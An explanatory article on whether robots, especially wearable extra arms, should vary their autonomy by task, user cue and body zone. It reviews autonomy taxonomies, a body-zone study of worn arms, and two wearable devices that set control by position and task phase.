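# Should a robot's autonomy depend on the situation? The case for varying control by context, user cues and body location, and the case for fixed levels

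## What it means for a robot's autonomy to depend on the situation

A robot's autonomy is the degree to which it works without human input. Designers can fix that degree or let it change with the task, the user's signals and the part of the body the robot is near. The choice matters a good deal for machines in close contact with people, such as feeding robots, cars and wearable robotic arms.

Suppose a mechanic wears an extra robotic arm on a harness, which engineers call a supernumerary robotic limb. When she holds out an open hand, the arm puts a screwdriver in it without waiting for an order. When her goggles slip, the arm can push them back up, but it needs her approval first because that movement ends at her face. The motors, software and wearer are the same in both cases, but the arm has more independence in the first. The next section looks at this pattern in a study of wearable arms.

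People who design and study robots disagree about whether control should vary with the situation. Varying it might make a robot arm safer and easier to live with, but it might also make the arm harder to check and predict. Much of the disagreement depends on what "autonomy" means and who varies the control.

### What a level of autonomy measures

The mechanic's arm performs several functions, and it need not be equally independent in all of them. Automation researchers therefore consider each function separately. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to carry out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: taking in information, analysing it, choosing an action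 and carrying it out. The designer has to decide which of these to automate and how far, and the level can differ for each.

Roboticists usually combine taking in information and analysing it into one step, and speak of sensing, deciding and acting. A machine's autonomy level for a given function is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting it does without a person's input. With the screwdriver, the arm senses the open hand, decides to pass the tool and moves. With the goggles, the arm still senses and moves, but the mechanic decides.

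Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, built a scale for service robots, which help people at home or at work. Their starting question was "what should a robot do, and to what extent", and their answer was a ten-point taxonomy. In the version that they published in 2014 the levels run like this:

| Level | Sensing | Planning | Acting |
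|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | person | person | person |
| Teleoperation | both | person | both |
| Assisted teleoperation | both | person | both |
| Batch processing | both | person | robot |
| Decision support | both | both | robot |
| Shared control, human initiative | both | both | robot |
| Shared control, robot initiative | both | both | robot |
| Executive control | robot | both | robot |
| Supervisory control | both | robot | robot |
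| Full autonomy | robot | robot | robot |

Decision support and the two kinds of shared control have identical entries in every column, but they differ in who makes the final decision. Under decision support, the person picks a plan and tells the robot to carry it out, as in the goggles case. Under shared control with human initiative, the robot does the task and the person may step in, which roughly describes the screwdriver. Under shared control with robot initiative, the robot also does the task, but asks the person for help when it gets stuck.

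A paper on care robots, *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults*, describes nearly the same choice from the user's side. A robot can wait for explicit agreement, or it can announce what it is starting and carry on unless the user objects. Waiting keeps the user aware and in control but requires a lot of back-and-forth. Carrying on requires less talk but risks making the user feel overruled. It is also a problem near the face, because objecting takes time and the arm is already moving.

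For hospital robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and is responsible for the result. A single label for the robot's autonomy can hide these distinctions.

### Why studies of autonomy disagree

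Some experiments find that people trust a robot more when it is more autonomous, and others find that they trust it less. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) think that both findings can be right. They cite one study of each kind. The study that found more trust seems to have measured how little a person intervened, while the one that found less trust seems to have measured how capable the robot's thinking was. This explanation is plausible, since people could react differently to a robot that needs no supervision and a robot that makes moral judgements. However, it is based only on reading the two papers, and nobody reran the experiments to test it.

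Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 papers and found that 238 used "autonomous" only as a label, without indicating what it meant. Another 235 defined the word or implied a definition, and 178 of those meant the absence of a human operator, which Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy. Their taxonomy has five more forms. Intentional autonomy is how far the robot itself pursues a goal while it runs, and shared autonomy is how far the person and robot both do so. Non-deterministic autonomy is how much of the robot's behaviour nobody specified beforehand. Cognitive autonomy is how much the robot reasons, and physical autonomy is how much it moves around.

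Most usefully, they treat human involvement and robot involvement as two separate quantities. Older scales tend to make the two add up to a fixed total, so that 90% human leaves 10% robot. A drone swarm doesn't fit such a scale, since an operator can be heavily involved while the drones also do a great deal. Nor does a robot that wanders at random, since it has neither an operator nor a goal. More robot autonomy therefore need not mean less human control. The mechanic's arm involves both robot and human heavily when it notices the slipping goggles, works out a safe path and then waits for approval. An experiment that compares a "high-autonomy" arm with a "low-autonomy" one can easily change both quantities together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the result.

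### Who sets the level, and when

An autonomy allocation assigns a level to each function or situation. It can be written as a function:

a(task, user cue, body zone) = level

A user cue is any signal from the user that the robot uses to set its behaviour. It can be deliberate, like a word, or involuntary, like a glance or a tensed muscle. A body zone is a region of the body with its own rules for how the robot may approach or act. For the mechanic, a(pass tool, open palm, hand) gives "act unasked" and a(adjust goggles, no cue, face) gives "ask first". A fixed level is the special case in which the function returns the same answer for every input, so the arm would either ask before every action, even passing a screwdriver, or never ask.

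When the answer does change with the input, the allocation is context-dependent. That still leaves open where the answer comes from.

Autonomy that depends on the situation can come from a table that engineers write before anyone puts the arm on. The arm acts on its own near the hand and asks first near the face. Its level of autonomy changes as it moves, following a fixed rule. This arm has little non-deterministic autonomy in the Chicago group's sense, although it relies on sensors to locate the face.

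In adaptable control, the wearer changes the robot's level of autonomy. Before climbing a ladder, the mechanic can set the arm to require her approval for every action, then switch it back when she returns to the ground. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes assistive robots with three levels that can be set to suit the task or the user's preference. At the lowest level, the user steers the robot by eye tracking, looks at an object to select it and issues each action through EEG, a recording of brain activity from the scalp. At the middle level, the user only looks at a landmark and the robot drives there. At the highest level, the user picks a food or drink and the robot does the rest.

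People may not use every level of autonomy they are offered. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people could set how much an AI did for them in switching electricity tariffs. Half raised it to semi-autonomous, the rest left it at the lowest level, and nobody chose full autonomy.

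The machine can also set the level of autonomy itself, which is called adaptive control. The arm's controller might infer from the mechanic's gaze and muscle tension that she has both hands full, and stop asking for permission before it steadies her goggles. In mixed-initiative control, either party can change the level: the arm goes back to asking first when its camera view gets poor, and the mechanic can raise or lower the level whenever she likes. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) uses "adjustable autonomy" for all of these, whether the change comes from a user's command, an algorithm tracking the task, or an inference about fatigue or engagement. The term is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish a mechanic pressing a switch from a controller guessing that she is tired.

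They use "fixed autonomy" to mean control that designers assign in advance and that stays the same *within* a segment of the task. An arm with one rule for the hand and another for the face could count as fixed under that definition, but it is context-dependent under the one used here.

The level can also change smoothly. In shared control, person and machine both contribute to the same movement at the same time, and Farhadi and colleagues give the usual formula:

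$$u_{final} = (1-\alpha)\,u_{human} + \alpha\,u_{AI}$$

Here u is a command such as a speed, and α runs from 0 (all human) to 1 (all machine). Suppose the mechanic steers the arm towards a shelf at 10 cm per second, but the controller computes a speed of 2 cm per second because her other hand is in the way. The arm moves at 8 cm per second if α is 0.25 and at 4 cm per second if α is 0.75. Designers can hold α constant or let it rise as the machine's confidence about what the person intends increases, or as an obstacle gets closer.

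Salikutluk and colleagues compared varying levels of autonomy with fixed ones in a study of 50 participants. In a computer game, each player sorted office deliveries with an AI agent drawn as a robot. Only the player could pick up documents and only the agent could pick up their labels, so they had to cooperate. The team earned five points for each completed folder or shelved book and one for binned trash. Depending on the situation, the agent could list its options and let the player choose, propose its best option and wait for confirmation, or switch tasks and report the switch. Teams did best with the agent that adjusted its autonomy, and players rated that agent the most intelligent.

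That was a proper comparison, and it is evidence for varying autonomy. But the adjusting agent followed rules that the researchers had written from earlier work and a pilot study, so its method falls between a fixed table and a machine's own judgement. It also had exact information about where the player and every object were. Its wrong guesses only lost points in a game, which is far less serious than the loss of an eye, which a worn arm could cause by guessing wrong.

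### Measuring the feeling of control

The two sides argue about both performance and whether the wearer still feels that she is the one acting. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, a person's feeling of causing and controlling an action and its results.

The obvious way to measure people's agency around robots is to ask them about it. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of human autonomy and agency around robots and found three that measured agency by questionnaire. Two used a single question about perceived control, and the third used several items, including some on responsibility and free will.

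Five studies used intentional binding to measure the sense of agency indirectly. A participant presses a key, a tone follows after a short delay, and the participant estimates the delay or reports where a clock hand stood. People tend to perceive the gap between their own voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was, and researchers interpret a shorter perceived gap as a stronger sense of agency. Two of the studies used the raw estimate, while three subtracted a baseline taken from trials in which nobody acted. Psychologists dispute what the effect reflects, since believing that one event caused another may be enough to make the gap seem shorter, even without intention. A more basic problem for the worn arm is that if it passes the screwdriver unasked, there is no keypress from which to measure the delay.

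The two methods sometimes agree. In two experiments with Cozmo, a small toy robot, people had less sense of agency when they did a task with the robot than when they did it alone. One experiment measured this with binding and the other with a questionnaire. It is unclear how far this result applies to a robotic limb worn on the shoulder, because Glawe and colleagues excluded robots that work only when attached to a body.

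Many experiments in this area are Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person operates a machine that participants believe is autonomous. These studies can show how people react to a behaviour that nobody has yet automated, but not whether a real controller would time it correctly.

### The case for each side

The argument for varying a robot's level of autonomy is that situations differ in what people need, what can go wrong and what each party knows. Salikutluk and colleagues hold this view, as do Farhadi and colleagues, who want assistance to follow the user's abilities and preferences. A survey in the review by Glawe and colleagues linked help given only when needed to a greater feeling of autonomy than constant help or no help, though younger respondents did better with no help. The office-game paper cites interviews about cyber incident response, in which people wanted the machine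 to have more autonomy when the stakes were low and wanted more control themselves when the stakes were high. In the game itself, the player could not always see the doorbell that announced a new delivery, so an agent that noticed it ringing had good reason to tell the player. *Human–Robot Interface for Embedding Sliding Adjustable Autonomy Methods* describes moving between levels as a compromise between full autonomy, which frees the operator's attention but can lead to danger, and full manual control, which is safer but slower.

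Hardly anyone explicitly argues that a robot should keep one level of autonomy in every situation. The case for fixed levels rests mainly on two worries about varying them. The first is that varied control is harder to check. With three tasks, four cues and five body zones, the arm has 60 situations to get right, plus the moments of switching, while a fixed level has a single rule. The second is that the wearer may lose track of who is in control, which a fixed level prevents. The closest statements of this position come from people who favour variation. Farhadi and colleagues warn that systems which act unpredictably, or often override the user without clear reason, frustrate people and lose their trust. They insist that users be able to tell what the system is doing and what it will probably do next. *Designing by Degree*, a paper on human-automation teams, calls for control that shifts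 dynamically, provided that safety, accountability and the operator's understanding are preserved. A fixed level easily meets the condition about understanding. A table of levels written in advance can come close if the wearer can remember it and the arm can reliably tell a hand from a face.

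## Wearable extra arms: different control rules for different parts of the body

The mechanic's two rules, one for her hand and one for her face, resemble rules that people wrote for themselves in a 2026 experiment with wearable robotic arms. Its first author, Hongyu Zhou of the University of Sydney, had already studied extra arms in virtual reality, where they can't hurt anyone. In *Juggling Extra Limbs*, Zhou, Kip and colleagues (2025) gave 14 people virtual arms to use alongside their own while moving objects. A hidden person supplied the arms' intelligence, a method known as Wizard-of-Oz.

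Participants varied how they controlled the arms with the complexity of the task and how intelligent the arms seemed. This affected how they managed the work, what they delegated and how far the arms felt like part of their bodies. *Synergistic Embodiment* (Zhou, 2026), a doctoral thesis that covers the study, reports that as the arms became more autonomous, people did less of the handling and more delegating and supervising.

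This is some evidence that people want to control an extra arm differently for different tasks. It provides little evidence about which parts of the body need more caution, because a virtual arm can pass through someone's chin without hurting them.

### Two robotic arms and a hidden operator

In *SRL Proxemics* (Zhou, Takashita and colleagues, 2026), eighteen people each wore a backpack with two physical robotic arms that had seven joints and humanlike hands. ("SRL" stands for supernumerary robotic limb, and proxemics is the study of how people manage the space around their bodies.) The same practised operator steered the arms in every session, standing out of the wearer's view and using a rod attached near the robot hand. The arms had soft padding, software limited their speed and reach near the torso, and participants had a stop button on the table.

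In the first task, participants exchanged a plain white cup with the arms ten times, sometimes receiving it and sometimes giving it, either on one side of the body or across the front. A few exchanges brought the robot hand towards the breastbone or under the arm near the waist. In the second task, participants and the arms sorted 20 snack packages by colour into two containers. A new package arrived every three to five seconds in an unpredictable place, so people had to decide quickly which ones to leave to the arms.

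Everyone did both tasks under two conditions, in an order that varied between participants. In the high-autonomy condition, the operator followed a script. When a participant gave a command or delegated part of the task, the operator completed it without asking for confirmation or giving a warning sound or light. The script also included small faults, such as a short delay or a joint that briefly froze, because real autonomous machines have them.

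In the other condition, participants wrote the rules. They watched the arm approach, hand over an object, hold something steady and withdraw. They criticised each movement and proposed changes, which the operator acted out immediately, and they kept revising until the arm behaved as they wanted. Then they did both tasks with the arms following their rules, which were a table fixed in advance by the wearer instead of an engineer.

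### Where on the body people wanted the arms

Zhou and colleagues recorded what participants said while working and in interviews afterwards, and assembled a map of the body from it.

| Part of the wearer's body | What participants wanted | How many of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Head and face | Keep an arm's length away | 17 |
| Elbow | Keep clear, by about a fist's width | 12 or 14 |
| Torso and waist | Enter briefly, when expected, and stay about a palm's width away | 13 |
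| Upper arm | Leave about a fist's width and signal clearly | 10 |
| Hands and forearms | Work freely, with brief contact allowed | 15 |
| Behind the back | Stay about an arm's length away; a soft hum helps | 14 |
| Neck | Little concern | 13 |

The elbow has two numbers because Zhou and colleagues give 12 in one passage and 14 in another. They warn that the counts measure how many people raised a point, not how strongly they felt about it. Even so, the contrast between the forearm and the elbow is striking, since they are only a few centimetres apart. Participants explained that a bump on the elbow hurts and makes them flinch.

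The rule for the head was less absolute than the figure of 17 out of 18 implies. Most participants said they rejected any approach to the head, however slow. But 15 said their comfort with the arm near the head depended on how predictable it was and how much control they had, and six would allow it briefly near the head or elbow if they had started the action or the task clearly called for it. One was happy for the arm to come close for a handover they had asked for and could stop. Eight people would also relax the rule for the torso, letting the arm come closer than usual when they were busy, for example while holding two parts together and needing a tool.

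So for many participants, a(task, user cue, body zone), in the notation of the previous section, depended on all three inputs. A controller that used only the body zone would block a handover near the face even if the wearer had just requested it, and would keep the arms away from the chest even if the wearer had both hands full.

Vision also affected where people wanted boundaries, and many participants drew the one around their head in the cone of space in front of their eyes. When the arm was behind their back, a soft hum let them follow it without turning around. People who were standing wanted extra room around their legs because their legs were holding them up.

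### Which parts of the robot arm could act alone

Participants also had different expectations for different parts of the robot. Sixteen of the 18 were happy for the robot's hand to grasp, align and pass things with little instruction. Fifteen wanted the wrist to support the hand with small adjustments, such as turning a cup to the right angle, but not to plan anything itself. Twelve wanted the robot's elbow to move only as a reflex, for instance to avoid a collision.

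They disagreed about the shoulder, which moves the whole limb. Eight would let it reposition itself to help the hand if it first gave a sound or movement cue. Nine rejected repositioning that crossed the middle of the body or came from the front.

An engineer could not implement these preferences literally. A robot hand has six coordinates, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm with seven joints has only one to spare. The controller can use that joint to swing the elbow in or out while the hand stays still, but it can't move the hand far without moving the elbow too. A workable version of "reflex only" would probably have the controller choose postures that keep the elbow away from the ribs and never let the elbow lead a movement.

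Participants also liked the arm to pause, move and pause again near the face and chest, which gave them time to prepare. They preferred curved paths and wanted the whole arm to rise together instead of the hand popping up in front of them. Slowness didn't reassure everyone. One participant said "Creeping makes me nervous" and preferred the arm to do its task quickly and move away.

A study of a humanoid robot provides separate evidence that arm posture matters. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a robot 1.18 metres tall walk towards 41 seated people at 0.4 metres per second. Each person clicked a mouse to stop it at the edge of what felt comfortable. The robot walked with its arms down or with its hands 25, 35 or 45 cm in front of its torso. People stopped it about 31 to 36 cm further away when its arms were fully extended than when they were down.

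That is less than the 45 cm the arms added, so the robot's hands ended up roughly 9 to 14 cm closer to the person than its torso had been with its arms down. People seem to have reacted to the outstretched arms without keeping a constant gap from the nearest part of the robot. Gao and colleagues then estimated how close the robot could come in each posture before more than 20% of people would stop it. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 metres. This supports rules that take account of the robot's posture as well as its distance. But the robot was not attached to anyone and its level of autonomy never changed, so the experiment does not directly show whether a worn arm should ask permission.

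### The three-zone policy

Zhou and colleagues condensed the interviews into a policy with three body zones. These are its main rules for distance and for passing an object:

| Zone | Parts of the body | Distance | Passing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Face, neck, midline of the torso | Arm's length by default | The wearer starts it or confirms once, and the arm gives a brief cue |
| Supervisory | Chest, shoulders, upper arms | A palm's or fist's width | Arm and wearer take turns; the arm pauses briefly and doesn't linger |
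| Utilitarian | Hands, forearms, space to the sides | Close, if predictable and useful | The arm acts on its own and clears the area afterwards |

Suppose the mechanic has a screwdriver on her right and needs it in her left hand. Her right-hand extra arm picks it up without asking, because the space at her side is utilitarian. To reach her left hand, the arm has to cross in front of her chest, so it pauses at the edge of that region, makes a sound and waits for her to confirm. Once she does, it crosses in one smooth curve about a palm's width from her body, with the tip of the screwdriver pointing away from her. Near her left hand it can act on its own again, so it turns its wrist to present the handle, lets go when she has a grip and moves away.

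The arm's autonomy has already changed twice, and the arm still has to return. The policy lets it withdraw without permission but requires her confirmation before it crosses the midline. An arm on her right shoulder that has reached her left hand must cross the midline on the way back, so the two rules conflict. Withdrawal should take priority, since an arm left across someone's chest is worse than one that retreats without permission. But an engineer would have to add that rule and look for other conflicts like it, which is one reason varied control is harder to check.

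The policy also departs from the interviews in two places, one of which is the neck. Thirteen of the 18 participants considered it a low-sensitivity area that rarely concerned them, but Zhou and colleagues put it in the critical zone with the face, without explaining why. The obvious justification is that the neck is easy to injure, but that is a judgement about danger, and the policy is supposed to describe what makes people comfortable. Industrial safety standards deal with danger separately, by setting force limits for each region of the body.

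The wearer's elbow, by contrast, is in none of the three zones, even though most participants wanted the robotic arm to stay away from it. It lies between the upper arm, which is supervisory, and the forearm, which is utilitarian. A programmer working from the policy alone could easily let the robotic arm brush past the elbow, where people most expected contact to make them flinch.

### What changed when people wrote the rules

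Zhou and colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and is a common sign of arousal. They took the peak within five seconds of the start of each movement, subtracted a baseline from just before it and standardised the results. When the arm approached, the median was 0.85 in the high-autonomy condition and 0.25 under the participants' own rules, a large effect (r = 0.74). The conditions did not differ significantly when the arm handed something over, held it steady or withdrew.

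Skin conductance can't distinguish fear from surprise or interest, but it was highest overall while the arm was approaching. People therefore seem to react most when the arm enters the space near their body and less to what it does once it is there.

In the questionnaires, median trust on a seven-point scale was 5.42 under the participants' own rules and 4.18 under high autonomy. Median distrust was 2.06 and 2.96, respectively. The test statistic for trust (z = 3.74) is about as high as possible with 18 people, so practically all of them must have trusted the arms more under their own rules.

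The result for perceived safety is much weaker evidence than the results for trust and skin conductance. The medians were 3.33 and 3.00 on a five-point scale. Each score averages three items, so the gap equals a one-point change on one item. Zhou and colleagues also made 18 comparisons between the two conditions, counting each phase and each questionnaire item or score. A standard correction for that many tests would leave the results for trust and for arousal on approach significant, but not the one for safety. They also report z = 2.282 for perceived safety as significant, but z = 2.310 for how lifelike the arms seemed as not significant. A larger z should have a smaller p-value, so there is an error somewhere in the reported statistics.

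Participants rated the arms as more intelligent but trusted them less in the high-autonomy condition. This resembles the disagreement between earlier studies of autonomy and trust, since a robot can look capable and still make the person next to it uneasy.

Participants also reported a stronger sense of agency under their own rules, agreeing more that the arm moved when they intended it to and that they were driving its movements. The hidden operator moved the arm in both conditions, so this feeling can't have come from physical control. It could have come from having written the rules, or just from knowing what the arm would do next.

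### Did the body zones cause the improvement?

The experiment can't answer this, because the two conditions differed in several ways at once.

The most important difference is that participants wrote one set of rules and not the other. People often like having control over a system even if the control does nothing. In two studies of social media feeds, *The Illusion of Control* found that people were more satisfied with their feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. The effect may be weaker for a worn arm, because it is much easier to judge whether a robot hand is near your eye than whether a setting has improved a news feed, but it could still raise people's scores on a trust questionnaire.

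Giving people more control can also increase trust without body zones. In *Do it my way!*, Kapoor, Chu and Chen (2023) had 17 people use a simulated robot arm that moved a spoon to a person's mouth. The same autonomous program ran the arm in every condition. On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.37 when participants couldn't intervene, 3.30 when they could stop the arm and 3.47 when they could also adjust its position. Most of the increase came from the ability to stop the arm. That ability can't explain the result of the wearable-arm experiment, where participants had a stop button in both conditions and nobody pressed it, but the feeling of having shaped the arm's behaviour might.

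Warnings could also explain the difference in skin conductance. Participants could ask for sounds, pauses and requests for confirmation in their own rules, while the operator's script for the high-autonomy condition ruled out added sounds and confirmations and allowed only one brief stop before a movement. A warning should matter most when the arm is approaching, which is when skin conductance differed. If writing the rules had simply made people calmer about the arm, one might expect lower arousal in the other phases too. This isn't conclusive, because arousal in those phases was already low and had less room to fall. But predictability seems to explain the skin conductance result better than having written the rules does.

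Participants had also seen and revised the arms' movements before the measured run under their own rules. They had less chance to get used to the scripted movements, and people usually react less to something they have seen several times. Zhou and colleagues varied the order of the two conditions, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the extra practice always came just before the participant-written run. They found no significant effect of order, but with 18 people they could easily have missed one. They also mention deliberate faults when describing the high-autonomy condition but not when describing the other one. If the operator left the faults out when acting on people's own rules, the arms would have seemed more reliable for that reason alone.

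The high-autonomy condition also varied by body location. The operator's script was to keep the arm well away from the head and face, preferably approach from the side, and never hover in front of the face. Participants were comparing their own rules with behaviour that already included some body zones, so the improvement can't be the difference between having zones and having none.

Zhou and colleagues tested only one relatively fixed level of autonomy, a high one, which is the biggest gap in their evidence on whether autonomy should vary. They didn't test an arm that asked before every movement. Such an arm would also give plenty of warning and leave the wearer in charge, so it might have earned just as much trust. It would probably have been slow, but they didn't measure speed or sorting mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how much time varying the autonomy saves.

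The study establishes only that many people, when they can choose, set different rules for different parts of their body, and that a worn arm that follows those rules makes them less aroused as it approaches and more trusting than one that acts without warning.

Even that comes from a single session of about an hour with people who were used to technology. Zhou and colleagues think this probably makes the results optimistic for the general public. People might relax their rules after a week with the arm, or tighten them after the first accident. The cup and snacks were also light and harmless, while a mechanic's extra arm might hold a drill.

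The study also used an operator in place of a real controller, and the operator could see where the wearer's elbow ended and the forearm began. A real arm would have to detect that boundary with its sensors while the wearer was moving, perhaps in a loose jacket. As of December 2026, no one seems to have replicated the study with real wearable arms.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

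A better test would have each participant write two sets of rules, one that could vary by body zone and one with a single rule for the whole body, such as "always ask before moving". Each participant would then do the tasks under four conditions: their own zoned rules, their own single rule, a stranger's zoned rules and a stranger's single rule. Software would run the arm, so an operator's expectations couldn't affect its movements. The faults, the amount of practice and the sound before each approach would be the same in all four conditions.

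People should prefer a stranger's zoned rules to a single rule they wrote themselves if body zones matter more than authorship, and the reverse if authorship matters more. A fifth condition, with the participant's own zoned rules but no warning sounds, would show how much the warnings contribute. The experimenters could also tell some participants that a stranger's rules were their own, to see whether believing they wrote the rules is enough to make people prefer them.

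Eighteen people would be too few, because detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions takes about 34 participants, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 90. The experimenters should also record how quickly and accurately people sort the packages, because an arm that needs approval before every movement could well get the highest trust ratings and still be useless when a new package arrives every four seconds.

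## Three wearable devices that set control by position, task phase and timing

A wearable device without a hidden operator needs a rule that its own sensors and software can apply. Engineers have built devices whose rules depend on where the robot is working, how far the task has progressed, or when the wearer decides to move.

### Position: whether the wearer can see the arm

*Reconfiguration of supernumerary robotic limbs for human augmentation* (2026) describes the Robogami Third Arm, which Mete, Bolotnikova and colleagues built at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The arm is made of folding, origami-inspired modules stacked end to end, each weighing 150 to 250 grams and containing three motors. The wearer can attach it to her chest, back or leg and lengthen it by adding modules, but a longer arm is weaker. Held straight out, one module can carry 3 kg, two can carry 1 kg and three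 can carry only 300 grams.

Mete and colleagues divide the space that the robot arm can reach into three regions. In the collaborative workspace, the wearer's own hands can reach too. The visible extended workspace is beyond her hands but in front of her, so she can see what the arm is doing. The non-visible extended workspace is out of both reach and sight. If R is the set of points the robot can reach, H the set her hands can reach and V the set she can see, then:

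$$C = R \cap H, \qquad E_V = (R \setminus H) \cap V, \qquad E_{NV} = R \setminus (H \cup V)$$

The control rule combines these regions with the type of task. Engineers fixed the control mode in advance for two cases. If the arm has to work together with the wearer's hands, she controls it manually, because an autonomous arm would need to know exactly what she intends. If it works separately and out of sight, it runs autonomously, because she can't see it to steer it. In every other case she chooses the mode. Autonomy leaves her more attention for other things, while manual control may make the arm feel more like part of her body.

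The regions depend on where the wearer mounts the arm and how long it is. On the chest, an arm with up to four modules is at most as long as her own, so its whole workspace is collaborative. A fifth module extends it beyond her reach. On the back, an arm needs seven modules to reach the space where her hands work, and with six or fewer its whole workspace is out of her sight. These figures assume an average body and count everything in front of the wearer as visible, even if a table blocks her view.

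Mete and colleagues demonstrated the rule with three tasks:

| Task | Position and length | Workspace | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a coffee cup steady | Chest, 2 modules | 100% collaborative | Autonomous, by choice |
| Pick objects up from the floor and hand them over | Front of the leg, 3 modules | 21% collaborative, 79% visible extended | Manual |
| Stir a fondue while the wearer chops ingredients | Back, 2 modules | 100% out of sight | Autonomous |

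The cup is within reach of the wearer's hands, but holding it still doesn't require coordinating with them, so either kind of control would work. When the arm picks things up from the floor, most of its workspace is beyond the reach of her hands, but the task ends with a handover, so she steers the arm with a joystick. The joystick is a miniature version of a three-joint module, and software converts its movements into commands for the arm's nine motors, so she doesn't have to control each one.

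These demonstrations show that the rule can run on a real device. Mete and colleagues didn't compare their arm with one that was always manual or always autonomous, and they didn't measure users' speed or their trust in the arm.

In one test of how well the arm could keep its end level, a single wearer leaned about 40 degrees in each direction. The average error was 4.2 degrees sideways and 3.0 degrees forwards and backwards, but the largest errors were 27 and 18 degrees. At 27 degrees, the coffee in a cup 8 cm wide rises about 2 cm on one side, so a full cup would spill. The test also relied on a motion-capture system, which few homes have, to track the wearer and the arm.

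### Why this rule conflicts with what wearers wanted

Participants in the wearable-arm experiment were most willing to let the arms act alone near their hands. But Mete and colleagues require manual control there whenever the arm and hands work together. The mechanic's extra arm would pass her a screwdriver by itself under the participants' rules, while Mete and colleagues' rule would require her to steer it to her hand, presumably with a joystick in her other hand.

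The two rules differ because Mete and colleagues started from the information that control requires, while participants in the other experiment were describing what felt comfortable. Participants could easily see a light touch on the hand coming, and such a touch rarely hurts. To hand over a screwdriver, an arm has to predict where the mechanic's hand will be and recognise when she has a firm grip, and Mete and colleagues don't trust it to read her intentions that well.

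The participants also had a human operator reading their intentions, an ability that Mete and colleagues think an autonomous arm lacks. Participants might have delegated less to software that let go of the cup too early. If so, the conflict should shrink as controllers get better at handovers.

The rules also conflict near the face. The EPFL rule allows an autonomous arm on the chest to hold a cup within reach of the wearer's mouth, because the task needs no coordination. The three-zone policy would require the wearer to start or confirm the movement.

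The EPFL rule makes the arm autonomous behind the wearer's back, where she is least able to notice a mistake, such as a spoon that has missed the pot and is spilling hot cheese. Mete and colleagues suggest that sound, touch or a camera image could give her enough information to steer the arm there. The soft hum that participants wanted from an arm behind them would provide a little of that information.

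A practical arm would need both kinds of rule. Information determines which levels of autonomy can work in a given place, and comfort and safety determine which of those the wearer should accept. In some places, there may be no acceptable level. For example, if the wearer can't see the arm behind her head well enough to steer it and doesn't want it moving there by itself, the arm should stay out of that area.

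### Phase: a hand that grasps by itself

A robotic hand from KTH, a university in Stockholm, changes its autonomy as a task progresses. Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Body, Two Minds*, mounted the hand and a camera on the wearer's left forearm. A headset on the forehead detects nods and head-shakes and plays spoken messages. The control scheme is a small state machine, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them:

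| Phase | What the person does | What the hand does | What ends the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Moves the arm towards a tool | Checks the camera image for tools it knows | A known tool comes within range |
| Grasping | Keeps adjusting the arm | Closes its fingers by itself | The software judges the grip secure, and the headset announces "grasped" |
| Holding | Carries and aims the tool | Keeps its grip | The person nods |
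| Using | Nods to switch the tool on or off | Works the trigger and keeps its grip | The person shakes their head |

Shaking the head overrides the software in every phase, opening the hand and returning it to searching. Once the hand is fully open, the software may make it grasp again, so the person also has to move the hand away from the tool. Opening the hand also releases whatever it is holding, which is fine for a thermometer but not for a drill.

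The designers fixed the level of autonomy for each phase in advance, but either the software or the person can trigger a change of phase. The software determines when to start grasping, and it treats the grip as secure when its neural network's output, which ranges from 0 to 1, passes 0.8. The person decides when to use the tool and when to let go. An engineer could easily check the four phases and the rules for moving between them, but it would be harder to check whether the network detects a secure grip correctly.

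Koczy and colleagues tested the hand with 44 people, who practised for five to ten minutes and then did five two-handed tasks three times. They scooped ice cream, drilled a hole, sprayed and wiped a board, measured the temperature of water and lit candles. The average time for all five tasks fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third. Most of the improvement came between the first and second trials, and the later change was not statistically significant. Participants got faster even though they earned a bonus only for completing every task, not for speed.

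However, about 30% of participants got no faster overall between the first trial and the third. The share of tasks completed rose from 84.5% to 89.1%, but that increase could be due to chance.

Each trial used a different version of the grasping software, in an order that varied between participants. One version completed 93.6% of tasks, and the other two completed 83.6% and 84.5%. Surprisingly, the best version had trained on the least varied images. All three learned from the same 250 demonstrations in front of a green screen, but Koczy and colleagues replaced the green background with random videos or pictures for the two weaker versions.

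They suspect that the best version closed the hand only when the view closely matched its training data, so people had to position the hand more carefully. Trials with that version averaged 280 seconds, compared with 249 and 263 for the others. This fits the explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, how readily a machine acts can matter as much as which phases of the task it controls.

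Participants rated the audio feedback 6.14 out of 7, the highest score for any component. The word "grasped" marks when control passes to the wearer, so it should reduce mode confusion, a user's false belief about which level of autonomy is active. But everyone heard the announcement, so the rating shows only that people liked it, not that it prevented mistakes. Head gestures, which the override depends on, scored only 4.84, partly because the headset had to be tight to detect them.

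The study shows that people can learn this scheme in under an hour, but not that it is better than a simpler one, because no group used a hand with a fixed level of autonomy. A useful comparison would be a hand that closed only when the wearer nodded, which would avoid unwanted grasps but require an extra gesture for every tool. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the division of labour and how much from doing the same five tasks three times.

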